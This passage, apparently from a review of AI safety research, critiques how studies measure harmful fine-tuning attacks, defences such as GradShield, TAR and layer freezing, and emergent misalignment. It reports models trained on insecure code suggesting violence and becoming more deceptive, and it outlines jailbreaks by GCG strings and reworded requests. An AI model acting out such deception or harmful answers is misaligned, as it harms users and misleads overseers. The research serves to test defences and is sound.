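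In each test below, they mixed 100 harmful examples with 1,000 harmless ones and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the result.

| Harmful examples | Before | Undefended | GradShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions with harmful answers | 4% | 98% | 1% |
| The same, with a helpful opening added to each answer | 4% | 100% | 7% |
| Milder toxic conversations | 4% | 16% | 6% |
| Identity-shift data, which looks harmless | 0% | 75% | 1% |

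In the second row, the attack reached 100% without the filter and 7% with it, so GradShield prevented 93 of the 96 points that the attack would have added. The 7% alone would mean little, because a weak attack could also have produced it. In the third row, the undefended attack added only 12 points, so even a defence that did nothing would have ended at 16%.

Someone who tested only with the weak attack would also have picked a defence that fails against a stronger one. Two simpler methods, which add examples of safe behaviour to the customer's data, ended at 0% and 2% on the milder conversations, better than GradShield's 6%. On the stronger attack's data, in the first row, the same two methods ended at 93% and 84%.

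GradShield reports in its abstract an attack success rate consistently below 6%, but the second row and the tests with more harmful data are exceptions. After one round of filtering, the rates were 1%, 2%, 26%, 45% and 95% as the harmful share rose from 10% to 90%. A second round brought the last three down to 1%, 0% and 25%. The harmful share had made no visible difference to the undefended model, but it made a large difference here because the defended model's scores still had room to rise.

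The filter also needs a model that refuses. When Hu and colleagues computed the scores with a model already trained on harmful data, the filter no longer separated harmful examples from harmless ones, and models trained on the examples it let through became highly harmful. They argue that a compromised model has no alignment left to preserve, but a released model that refuses as rarely as Mistral would probably also filter poorly, even though nobody has attacked it.

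*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (September 2026) tested two earlier defences, Vaccine and Booster, and a hybrid of the two. All three defended models refused all ten test requests before the attack. Afterwards the hybrid model refused two, the Vaccine model three and the Booster model five. The study did not include an undefended model, so these results don't show whether the defences helped. If an undefended model would have refused none after the attack, all three defences helped, but if it would have refused three, the hybrid did worse than no defence.

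The paper also warns that its experiment used only ten requests and one run per method, with no fixed seed. In a second run, the same hybrid refused four requests instead of two. The gap between five refusals and two isn't statistically significant (p = 0.35), and the paper estimates that confirming a difference of that size would take about 40 requests per method. Even the perfect refusal rate before the attack is uncertain with so few requests.

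### A control for restricted training

Some defences need a further comparison. Lee and colleagues froze a model's lower layers so that the attack could change only the upper ones. Freezing more than half of a network might weaken any training, harmful or not, so they added a control in which they froze the same number of layers starting from the top. The next table gives refusal rates for attacks with small amounts of data.

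| Model and number of examples | Before | Undefended | Lower layers frozen | Upper layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 5 | 92–96% | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| OLMo-2-7B, 25 | 99–100% | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu-3-8B, 25 | 99–100% | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 25 | 97–99% | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi-1.5-9B, 10 | 93–94% | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

The position of the frozen layers clearly matters on Llama, but freezing either end preserved most refusals on Yi, so the Yi result isn't evidence that the lower layers are special. Lee and colleagues couldn't test OLMo-2-13B this way because their attacks with five and ten examples had failed even without a defense.

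With 100 harmful examples, freezing the lower layers no longer helped, and all six models ended up refusing only 0% to 4% of requests. On Llama, the defence worked at ten examples but had collapsed by 25. It could still help a company whose customers include a little harmful data by accident. When 5% of a customer's 100 examples were harmful, Llama with frozen layers still refused 74% to 92% of requests, compared with 0% to 10% without freezing. When 15% were harmful, it refused only 8% to 14%. Reporting how much harmful data it takes to defeat a defence is more informative than reporting one success rate, particularly since an attacker can choose how much to use.

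### Tamper resistance under longer attacks

Filtering data and freezing layers work only while a company controls the training. Once it publishes a model's weights, anyone can train the model in any way. Tamper-resistant training, known as TAR and dating from 2024, tries to prepare a model for this. The developer simulates attacks on the model during safety training and adjusts the original weights so that the attacked version would still resist. In outline, the training minimises:

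loss = L(θ) + λ × R(θ′)

L(θ) measures how unsafe or incapable the current model is, and θ′ is the model's weights after a simulated attack. R is large if the attack succeeded, and λ sets how much R counts. The developer can simulate only a limited set of attacks, so the protection may not extend to others. Qi and colleagues later retested TAR and another defence, RepNoise, and found that changes such as a new random seed, different training software or other data overturned the original conclusions.

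In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) changed only the length of the attack. They applied six defences, including Vaccine and Booster but not TAR, to four released chat models. They then trained the defended models and undefended versions on 9,000 harmful examples, three times over, at three learning rates. At 21 points during training, they measured harmfulness with a StrongREJECT judge, on a scale from 0 to 1, and general ability with multiple-choice questions.

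All 72 defended runs ended with a more harmful model than they started with. This count has limited value because a model that starts near the minimum harmfulness score has little room to fall. One defended model started at 0.013, and the smallest rise in any run was only 0.022. The average rise of 0.372 is more serious, as is the comparison with undefended models. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one ended at 0.528.

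Those scores are far below the top of the scale, so the scale's upper limit can't explain why they are so close. The defences may have stopped making any difference. The training data may also have limited the scores, because a model that learns to imitate the collection's answers probably won't give much better ones. In that case, the final scores could mask differences in how quickly the defences failed. Scores during training give little support to this for most runs, because harmfulness usually rose within the first pass through the data, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model.

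Defences like these alter the model before its release, so readers need the starting scores of both the undefended and defended models as well as the final scores. Otherwise, the gain from extra safety training may look like resistance to the attack. The undefended Zephyr-7B, for example, was already more harmful at release than most of its defended versions.

The clearest exception to the erosion was the VAA defence on Zephyr, which kept harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout. But this model scored only 0.425 on the ability test before the attack, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr, and fell to 0.378 at the highest learning rate. Its low harmfulness may partly reflect its lower ability. With VAA on Qwen3-8B, harmfulness rose to 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, close to chance. An attacker would have gained little from that model, so the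 defence gave some protection that the harmfulness score alone doesn't show.

The attack sometimes made the model more capable as well as more harmful. When Llama-2 was defended with Vaccine, its harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393. Its ability also rose, from 0.451 to 0.537, perhaps because further training undid some of the defence's side effects.

Each run used one seed, and all the attacks used the same data, so small differences between defences are unreliable. Zloczower and colleagues also chose the settings of four defences using the same ability questions on which they report results. Still, attack length clearly matters. The hybrid study trained on 500 harmful examples once, whereas these attacks presented 54 times as many. A defended model that still refuses half of all requests after the shorter attack may refuse none after the longer one.

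### What the attack doesn't have to teach

A low score may also reflect the kind of attack tested. Kuo and colleagues reported in May 2026 that safeguarded models scoring below 10% reached 16% to 96% under attacks that involve no harmful training.

Repairs made after an attack can look better than they are for a similar reason. Lee and colleagues found that removing the two largest components of the weight change restored refusal to at least 76% on four models. But the same repair recovered only about a third of the original refusal after longer ordinary training on Llama-3.1-8B, and none against an attack designed to defeat it. Another repair restored 98% refusal on Qwen2.5-14B, but the repaired model also refused 66% of plainly harmless requests, all of which the original had answered.

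Harmful fine-tuning seems to leave much of the model's knowledge in place. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the original models' activations to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the attacked models. Given one request of each kind, the classifier scored the harmful one higher 89% to nearly 100% of the time on the attacked Llama models, compared with 50% for guessing. The attacked models had stopped refusing, but they still represented the two kinds of request differently.

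That ability doesn't come mainly from safety training. Classifiers trained on three pretrained-only models were right 91% to 94% of the time, compared with 95% to 98% for the released versions. This is hard to reconcile with the weak signal that Messenger found in pretrained-only Llama, but the tests differ. Messenger used pairs of requests with similar wording, whereas in Lee and colleagues' data the words alone were enough to get about 84% right. Some of the separation Lee and colleagues found may reflect vocabulary rather than an understanding of harm.

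The model's knowledge of how to answer harmful requests must also come from earlier training. Fine-tuning on five examples removed nearly all of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals on a test with 100 requests, and five examples can't have taught it the answers to so many. In tests by Dombrowski and colleagues, removing safeguards hardly changed accuracy on dangerous subjects, which also suggests that the models already had the knowledge.

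A defence that only slows learning from harmful data protects little if the starting model already knows what the attacker wants. The defence also has to block every other way of getting the model to use that knowledge, or damage the model's abilities enough to make it useless to the attacker. Slowing learning could be valuable if the model lacks the knowledge, perhaps because its developer kept the relevant texts out of pretraining, since the attacker then has to supply it.

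## Fine-tuning that induces misbehaviour: starting near zero, or from an invented task

Fine-tuning can also make a model misbehave on questions unrelated to its training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. When they asked it about other subjects, it sometimes suggested violence as a way to make quick money or argued for wiping out humanity. This is called emergent misalignment, and some helpful-only models also show it. Unlike a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests after training on harmful data, an emergently misaligned model gives harmful answers when the user hasn't asked for anything harmful.

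Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the GPT-4o experiment with a control model trained on secure code. The insecure-code model refused 98.1% of StrongREJECT requests and the control refused 99.0%. But on a test of deception, the insecure-code model scored 26.9% and the control 50.0%. Measuring only refusal would not have revealed this difference, even though refusal rates had plenty of room to fall.

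The starting model usually shows very little of this misbehaviour, so the measured rate has nearly the whole scale in which to rise. On Betley and colleagues' eight original questions, the control gave misaligned answers 0.2% of the time and the insecure-code model 7.5%. A low rate after training is harder to interpret, because the model may be resistant to the effect, the training may have been too weak to produce it, or the test may have missed the change.

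### How often the effect replicates

Schreiber and Goldstein also trained 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and separately on secure code. They used two random seeds for all but one model. Each trained model wrote three completions for each of 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. A model counts as emergently misaligned if it scores significantly lower after training on insecure code than after training on secure code.

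The table shows how many points lower seven of the models scored after fine-tuning on insecure code. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. The kind of starting model is inferred from its name.

| Starting model | Kind | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 671B | Chat | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, 671B | Pretrained-only | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | Chat | 1.02* | 1.21* |
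| Llama-3.1-70B | Pretrained-only | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Chat | 0.33 | −0.37* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | Pretrained-only | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | Chat | 0.29 | 0.24 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed the effect with both seeds. The three pretrained-only models in the table showed it only with the second seed, and the five models not listed did not show it with either. A study using only the first seed would therefore have found two affected models, rather than the five found with the second.

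Pretrained-only models shifted more than chat models of the same size at 30 and 70 billion parameters, but at 671 billion the chat model shifted much more, so neither type is consistently more prone to the effect. The two 70-billion models come from different Llama releases.

Some of the models that seem unaffected may just have noisier scores. With the first seed, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base's drop of 1.34 points below its control was not significant, but Qwen3-235B's smaller drop of 1.02 points was. The number of significant results therefore depends partly on how much each model's answers vary.

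Across the 12 models and GPT-4o, larger models tended to shift more (r = 0.67). Schreiber and Goldstein suggest a threshold of about 200 billion parameters, but acknowledge that two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o, could be responsible for the correlation. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size, so its place in the ranking is based on an outside estimate.

When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 scored significantly worse on the same 240 sentences. The smaller models' results with insecure code therefore don't show that they resist emergent misalignment in general. Insecure code may be a weaker trigger. But the sentences are about safety and harm, which are close to the subject of the bad medical advice, so some of the change may be what the training directly taught.

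The sentence test also missed changes that TruthfulQA detected. After training on insecure code, 13 combinations of model and seed became less accurate on TruthfulQA, while 7 became misaligned on the sentence test. Of the 15 combinations affected on either test, 5 were affected on both.

Models that started out more aligned lost more points after training on insecure code (r = −0.60). This could be because a model with a higher score has further to fall, or because the loss is calculated from the starting score and so shares its random error. The starting score did not predict the difference between the insecure-code model and its control (r = −0.15), so a high starting score doesn't seem to make a model more vulnerable to insecure code in particular.

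### Stopping before the misbehaviour appears

Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model about every five training steps and looked for the last version that did not score significantly below its control. In the seven combinations that became misaligned, this version had learned 93% of the insecure-code task on average. DeepSeek-V3.1 with the first seed had learned 93% by step 8 of 40, and its alignment fell sharply afterwards. In the worst case, one run of Qwen3-235B, stopping at this version left a quarter of the task unlearned.

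So a researcher who stops early may see no misalignment in a model that would have become misaligned with more training. This is a strong reason to report results at several points during training, along with how well the model has learned the task. GPT-4o's fine-tuning service doesn't provide intermediate versions, so Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance, and its gap from the control shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56.

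Their rule for calling a version safe is too lenient, because a large difference can still be statistically insignificant. Under this rule, the fully trained DeepSeek-V3.1-Base would count as safe with the first seed, although it scored 1.34 points below its control. Choosing the last version that passes also makes it more likely that the chosen version passed by luck. A better rule would require enough data to exclude any shift larger than a stated size.

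Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 got worse by about as much as its secure-code control, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version. Training had apparently already changed Qwen3-235B in a way that the neutral sentences did not reveal. When models were fine-tuned on medical advice, misalignment appeared after they had learned only 39% of the task on average, and no model could learn 90% of the task without becoming misaligned.

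### Eight behaviours instead of one rate

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately. The researchers trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets, such as insecure code, wrong legal advice and wrong mathematics, and tested them on up to 3,202 prompts. They left out prompts on the subject of the training data, so that a model trained on bad medical advice is not counted as misbehaving for giving more of it.

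For each behaviour, they report a shift, which is the rise in the misbehaviour rate divided by the largest possible rise. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now misbehaves every time. Chen and colleagues measured improvements in safety the same way. Dividing by the largest possible rise matters here because only some of the behaviours start near zero. Before training, all eight models had rates below 1% for anti-human statements, but between 40% and 70% for deception.

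The next table shows why one overall number can mislead. It gives the results for Gemma-4-31B, averaged over the 13 datasets. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Behaviour | Rate before | Change in points | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 70.3% | +12.3 | 0.425 |
| Anti-human statements | 0.0% | +6.6 | 0.066 |
| Abusive content | 5.4% | +4.3 | 0.046 |
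| Dangerous content | 2.5% | +3.1 | 0.032 |
| Discrimination | 2.0% | +1.3 | 0.014 |
| Sycophancy | 5.8% | +1.1 | 0.011 |
| Hallucination | 22.7% | +0.1 | 0.001 |
| CBRN | 3.7% | −0.1 | 0.000 |

Gemma-4-31B's overall shift is 0.079, the second lowest of the eight models, and deception makes up about 70% of it. Someone who saw only the overall figure might think the model had hardly changed.

Adjusting for headroom also makes the change in Gemma's deception look larger, because the model was already deceptive 70% of the time. Deception rose by more points in Qwen3-8B (17.8, from a starting rate of 56%), but its adjusted shift of 0.408 is slightly smaller than Gemma's. Which model changed more therefore depends on whether the change is adjusted for headroom. Domingues and colleagues publish the starting rates and raw changes, so readers can make both comparisons.

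They also asked the trained models Betley and colleagues' eight questions. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on these questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Training on one of the mathematics datasets also produced a rate of 0.00, but a shift of 0.31 in deception. There were 1,317 pairs of trained models with identical rates on the eight questions. Within a pair, the largest difference on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, about four times what sampling error would produce.

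The single rate is still useful for measuring how much a model has changed overall, because it correlates strongly with the average of the eight shifts (ρ = 0.84) and the behaviours tend to rise and fall together. But it doesn't show which behaviours changed, especially when the change is in deception.

### Controls, lost ability and weak training

For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. The average shift was 0.233 after the harmful versions and −0.023 after the controls, so the content of the answers caused nearly all of the change. For deception, the controls shifted by −0.114, so training on good answers made the models less deceptive. Comparing only with the starting model therefore understates the effect of the harmful answers.

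The control for insecure code is less closely matched, since it shares fewer than 5% of its prompts with the insecure version. Ministral-3-14B had a shift of 0.275 after this training, which was meant to be harmless, while no other control produced a shift above 0.090. Part of its shift after insecure code may therefore come from training on code of any kind.

A model can also give worse answers because it has become less able. Domingues and colleagues measure this with separate tests of science knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. Ministral-3-14B had by far the largest overall shift, 0.565, but its ability also fell by 6.7 points, which may explain part of the shift. Across all the trained models, lost ability was only weakly related to hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination, the behaviours where it could most easily be mistaken for misbehaviour.

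The benchmark excludes incoherent answers before scoring. In Qwen3-8B, the share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 percentage points, so its shifts are measured on fewer answers, which may not be typical of the rest.

The lowest result, an overall shift of 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, probably reflects weak training. The researchers used LoRA, which trains small added sets of weights and leaves the original weights frozen. Most of this model's layers are designed differently from those in the other models, and in 48 of the 64 the added weights did not reach the part that combines information across the text. The model's ability, coherence and refusal rate also barely changed. If it had learned the harmful task without misbehaving more broadly, at least some of these measures would probably have shifted.

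The two datasets that directly teach sycophancy and hallucination can show whether the training was strong enough to test the model's resistance to any misbehaviour. If Qwen3.8-27B becomes no more sycophantic after training on sycophantic answers, the training was too weak.

Domingues and colleagues find no clear relationship between size and susceptibility in models of up to 70 billion parameters. This seems to contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, but all of these models are well below the proposed threshold. Domingues and colleagues also trained each model only once per dataset, and their confidence intervals cover only the choice of test prompts. The true uncertainty is probably much larger, since two seeds disagreed for three of the 11 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained twice.

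### A task that no model has seen

Another way to get headroom is to invent a task on which the starting model should have no learned preference. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to study midtraining, which continues pretraining on documents describing how an AI should behave. Developers hope that a model trained on these documents will generalise correctly from later fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning examples are incomplete or ambiguous.

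In their fictional world, an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. It can follow the Charter, a set of rules about things like a crew's skill and how long it has waited for work, or it can choose the cheapest crew, which the researchers call the Coin motive. None of the Charter's rules concern price, so a computer can change what the crews charge to generate cases in which the two motives agree or conflict. Each case has one right answer under each motive, so no judge is needed.

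Baines and colleagues midtrained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the Charter. They midtrained a second copy on text about clerks who choose the cheapest crew, and a control on unrelated text. After general instruction training, all three learned the task from the same 8,192 examples, in which the Charter's choice was also the cheapest. The examples therefore fit either motive, and the test used cases where the two conflict.

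The Charter model then followed the Charter 90% of the time, and the Coin model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones favouring the opposite motive, these rates fell to 13% and 46% respectively.

| Midtraining | Choice counted | Ambiguous examples only | With 2% conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | Charter crew | 90% | 13% |
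| Control | Charter crew | 37% | 5% |
| Coin | Cheapest crew | 92% | 46% |
| Control | Cheapest crew | 55% | 9% |

Charter midtraining led the control by 53 points when the examples were ambiguous, but by only 8 points once 2% of them conflicted. The lead also shrank in log-odds, from about 2.7 to 1.0, so the lower limit of the scale explains only part of the drop.

The Coin model's advantage over the control, by contrast, was 37 points both before and after the conflicting examples, and the log-odds difference hardly changed either. The conflicting examples moved both models by the same amount, so they didn't erase the effect of midtraining. Baines and colleagues write that the Coin model then follows the Charter, but in their full results it still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often, 46% to 38%.

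This persistence may be specific to one model or one run. In Gemma-3-27B, the Coin advantage shrank from 37 points to 6 in the same comparison. Most results come from a single run, and the controls suggest how much runs can differ. Four Gemma-3-27B controls, which had been trained on different amounts of unrelated text, followed the Charter between 26% and 43% of the time after the same ambiguous examples.

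The Charter model trained on ambiguous examples and the one trained with 2% conflicting examples differed sharply only when they had to assign crews. They answered questions about the rules roughly equally well and were about equally likely to say they would put rules before profit, so asking them about the Charter did not reveal the change.

### Where the control also reaches the maximum

In another experiment, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that all followed the Charter's seven rules for choosing a crew, but only five of the rules ever decided the answer. On those five, the GLM model with Charter midtraining and the control both reached 98%, and even the Coin model reached 92%. The examples had taught the rules so well that midtraining could barely improve the scores.

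A difference between the models could appear only on the two undemonstrated rules, where the control chose correctly 19% of the time and the Charter model 53%. For Gemma-3-27B, the rates were 26% and 37%. Midtraining helped, but neither model came near the 98% that direct examples produced. The gain shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of these two rules from the midtraining documents and left only descriptions.

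A second invented task, a fictional programming language called Python 4, gave a less favourable result. Fine-tuning on half of the language's rules made models use the other half less often. Success at coding problems still rose with more midtraining, even on problems meant to need the other half, because the models found solutions that avoided those rules.

### How clean an invented baseline is

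A model can start with a preference even when the task is fictional. The Charter resembles familiar ideas about fairness, and a model may have learned from ordinary text that cheaper is better. Baines and colleagues acknowledge this and say they adjusted the prices until the control chose the two options about equally often. That roughly worked for GLM-4.5-Air and Gemma-3-27B, but the Gemma-3-12B controls still chose the cheapest crew 62% to 74% of the time.

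The 4-billion-parameter Gemma chose the cheapest crew about 80% of the time in every arm, whatever its midtraining. The researchers report its results in an appendix but left it out of their headline comparisons because midtraining had no effect on it at any amount they tried. Their finding that midtraining works across model sizes therefore applies only to the models of 12 billion parameters and above.

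Charter midtraining may have had some effect on the small model. When 2% of the examples favoured the Charter, the version with the most Charter midtraining followed it 26% of the time, compared with 11% for its control. This is only one run, but it suggests that a strong preference for low prices may have hidden a weak effect when the examples were ambiguous. The model could learn the rules, since it followed them about 95% of the time when every example did. The test might have been fairer if the Charter crew had been only slightly more expensive.

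Invented tasks have a large advantage in that researchers can adjust the baseline this way. They can't easily change how strongly a released model tends to refuse to help with a bomb, but they can change what a crew charges in an invented task. Computer-generated answers also remove the judge errors that matter so much when the baseline is near zero.

The drawback of an invented task is that it is far removed from real safety behaviour. Following the Charter involves no harm and no refusals, and the GLM model had learned its preference only from documents. In the ambiguous training set, only the 164 conflicting examples distinguished the motives, so their large effect is not surprising. A released chat model has usually seen many direct examples of refusal, so 2% may be a poor guide to how much conflicting data it can withstand. However, Lee and colleagues removed most refusals from several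 released models with 5 to 25 harmful examples, so learned behaviour can also be fragile outside invented tasks.

In one version of the experiment, Baines and colleagues started closer to a real assistant by adding the weight changes from midtraining to the released chat version of Gemma-4-26B-A4B. They then fine-tuned it on the dispatch examples. After ambiguous examples, the model followed the Charter 40% of the time, compared with 20% for its control. With 2% conflicting examples, it followed the Charter 29% of the time, and the control stayed at 20%. Midtraining had a smaller effect here than in GLM-4.5-Air, but the conflicting examples reversed less of it. The two models differ in design and size as well as in their earlier chat training, so repeating the experiment on the released chat version of GLM-4.5-Air would give a cleaner comparison.

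## Measuring change in a model that refuses almost everything

Developers usually want to know how a training method affects the chat model they already have, even if that model refuses nearly every test request. To keep it as the starting model, researchers have to change the test so that it leaves room to measure improvement. They can use more requests or harder ones, change the conditions in which the model answers, or use a finer measure than a count of harmful answers. Most of these changes also alter what the result means.

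### How many requests a small change needs

The simplest option is to keep the same kind of request and use many more of them. If two models answer separate sets of independent requests, each model needs roughly this many:

requests per model = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true harmful response rates. The factor 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of a 5% chance of a false alarm when the models don't differ and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

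| Change in harmful response rate | Requests per model |
|---|---|
| 40% → 20% | about 80 |
| 20% → 10% | about 200 |
| 10% → 5% | about 430 |
| 2% → 1% | about 2,300 |

Every row halves the rate, but the last needs almost 30 times as many requests as the first. AdvBench has only 520 requests, and they overlap in subject. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) point out in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* that 25 of them contain the word "bomb".

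Giving both models the same requests can reduce the number needed. Suppose training lowers the failure rate from 2% to 1% without causing any new failures. Six changed answers, all in the same direction, are then enough for a significant result, and a test with about 790 requests has an 80% chance of producing at least six. If the two models fail on unrelated requests, the test again needs about 2,300.

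Zero failures in 300 requests is compatible with a true failure rate near 1%, because a model with that rate would pass all 300 about one time in 20. A longer test narrows the range of plausible rates, but only for the kind of request it contains.

Repeating a request many times shows whether a persistent user would eventually get a harmful answer, and it magnifies small differences between models. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 256 is 92%. At 0.5% per answer, it is 72%, so a difference of half a percentage point grows to 20 points. If all requests carried the same risk, detecting the difference would take about 53 requests per model, compared with about 4,700 when each request gets a single answer. But the 53 requests would need about 13,500 answers per model.

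Real requests carry very different risks. About half of the jailbreak prompts that Gupta and colleagues tried never drew a harmful answer in 64 attempts. Repeated answers to one request therefore tell us less about the average rate than answers to new requests do:

effective number of answers = n × K / [1 + (K − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of requests, K is the number of answers to each, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same request. With 200 requests, eight answers each and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,600 answers provide about as much information as 360 independent ones.

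### Harder requests

An attack can reveal differences between models that refuse plain harmful requests about equally often. Meade and colleagues compared chat models that had gone through preference training (RLHF or DPO) with models that had learned to refuse only by imitating safe answers. On five lists of plain harmful requests, most of the imitation-trained models refused about as reliably as the preference-trained ones, although Vicuna-7B and Koala-7B were clearly less safe. Meade and colleagues then used GCG to search for a single string that would draw harmful answers to 25 AdvBench requests. They report how much adding the string raised the harmful response rate, so harmful answers that a model would have given anyway don't count towards the attack.

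After 100 search steps, the rise was zero for the preference-trained Llama 2 7B Chat and Starling-7B-β, but at least 40 points for the imitators. Meade and colleagues had made one of the imitators by fine-tuning the base Llama 2 7B on answers from Llama 2 7B Chat. It refused plain requests almost as reliably as the chat model, which showed that it had learned when to refuse, but its refusals gave way to the attack much faster.

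It is less clear that preference training explains the difference. Meade and colleagues also trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on one dataset twice, once by imitation and once with DPO, and attacks succeeded against the DPO version just as quickly. They suspect that the model or the dataset was too small for DPO to work well. But this is their only comparison with matched data and weights, so the other models may differ because of how much safety data and testing they received.

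The test was also small, with only 25 requests, so each one changes the score by four percentage points. Llama 2 Chat seems more resistant in this test than in HarmBench, where GCG succeeded about 30% of the time. That may be because this test required one string to work for all 25 requests.

An attack can also be so strong that it hides differences between models. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) reworded harmful requests in 20 styles and reported the most effective style for each model. With their reasoning mode off, Qwen3 models of four sizes complied with 93% to 95% of requests in the style that worked best on each, which leaves almost no room to compare them. When the requests kept their original wording and a different judge scored the responses, the same models' compliance rates ranged from 16% to 47%.

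Harder requests can also reverse the ranking of two models. Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 13.1% of the original requests and VibeThinker-3B, a small model tuned for reasoning, with 38.5%. Under the most effective style for each model, Qwen complied with 91.5% and VibeThinker with 58.8%. VibeThinker may not be as resistant as this suggests, because it often fails to reach a final answer, and some of the styles encode the request in a form that a weak model may not understand.

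### The same request in another form

Requests that are not attacks can also reveal more. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can answer a question about a picture or mark an object in it with a box or a point. A robot or a computer program can then act on the marked location. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. The two requests in each pair share an image and an intent, but one asks for an answer in words and the other for a location. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse both. The table gives the model's refusal rates.

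| Test | Questions, before | Questions, after | Locating, before | Locating, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSU (direct harm) | 78.0% | 92.9% | 9.7% | 96.5% |
| BBQ-V (stereotypes) | 88.8% | 93.0% | 15.0% | 92.8% |
| Asimov-2.0 (robot safety) | 45.7% | 79.9% | 4.9% | 68.9% |

On Asimov-2.0, whose subject was not in the training data, the starting model refused 45.7% of questions but only 4.9% of locating requests. After training, it refused 68.9% of locating requests (113 of 164, up from 8). The ceiling is clearest on BBQ-V, where refusal of questions could rise by at most 11.2 percentage points. It rose by 4.2 points, while refusal of locating requests rose by 77.8.

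The ceiling explains only part of that contrast. On BBQ-V, the log-odds of refusal rose by about 0.5 for questions and 4.3 for locating requests, so training changed how the model handles locating requests more. Only about one in six of the refusals in the training data were responses to questions. The locating test therefore shows whether refusal extends to outputs that a machine might act on, rather than revealing a hidden improvement in how the model handles questions.

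Shayegani and colleagues also trained a version whose safety data contained only questions. It refused 88.3% of BBQ-V questions, less than 5 points below the fully trained model, but it refused none of the locating requests, while the fully trained model refused 92.8% of them. In a test that used only questions, the two models would have looked nearly equal.

The judge counts a box around an irrelevant object as a refusal, so a model that had become worse at finding objects would look safer. But accuracy on harmless pointing tasks hardly changed, from 65.5% to 65.4%. The format may also have left the starting model no way to decline, but when a system prompt offered dummy coordinates for that purpose, refusal of locating requests on Asimov-2.0 rose only from 4.9% to 11.0%.

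### Removing the safety instruction

A model may refuse reliably only when instructed to. Latif and colleagues used a system prompt containing an explicit safety policy while training VibeThinker-3B to refuse. They expected that, without this prompt, the model would always give harmful answers to many difficult requests, leaving no safe answers to reward. They tested the model without the prompt because people who download an open model may not use a system prompt.

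The experiments used three methods. The first, an evolution strategy, makes 30 copies of the model with random noise added to their weights, scores them, and moves the model's weights towards those of the better copies. The second, ESPG, does the same but also pulls the weights back towards the starting model. The third, GRPO, samples eight answers to each request and makes the better ones more likely.

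GRPO had the highest average training reward, 0.855 out of 1, while the plain evolution strategy and ESPG stayed below 0.8. But on 200 harmful requests without the safety instruction, the model's harmful response rate was 15.4% before training and 15.2% after GRPO. The rate fell to 13.8% after the plain evolution strategy, a drop that could be due to chance, and to 9.9% after ESPG.

GRPO may have taught the model to follow the safety instruction without teaching it to refuse when the instruction is absent. The experiment can't confirm this, because the requests and the sampling settings also changed between training and the test. Testing the GRPO model on the same 200 requests with the instruction restored would show how much the instruction matters.

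GRPO's training reward may also have had a ceiling. Before training, VibeThinker answered 583 of the 800 harmful requests in GRPO's training set safely, even without the safety instruction. GRPO learns from differences between answers to the same request, so a request that always draws safe answers raises the average reward but teaches the model little. The two evolution methods used only 30 requests, half of them harmless, so their rewards aren't comparable with GRPO's.

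ESPG and the plain evolution strategy can be compared fairly because they share the same data and settings. ESPG's harmful response rate was 3.8 points lower, but each method had only one training run, and the model that graded the answers during training also graded the test answers.

The effect of a test condition is easier to interpret when the model's weights stay the same. Latif and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, and the rate of harmful final answers was higher with it on at every size. The rate rose from 31.7% to 40.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 18.3% to 20.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model, although chance could explain the smaller rise. Testing refusals in only one mode would not have shown whether they held in the other.

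### The probability of a refusal

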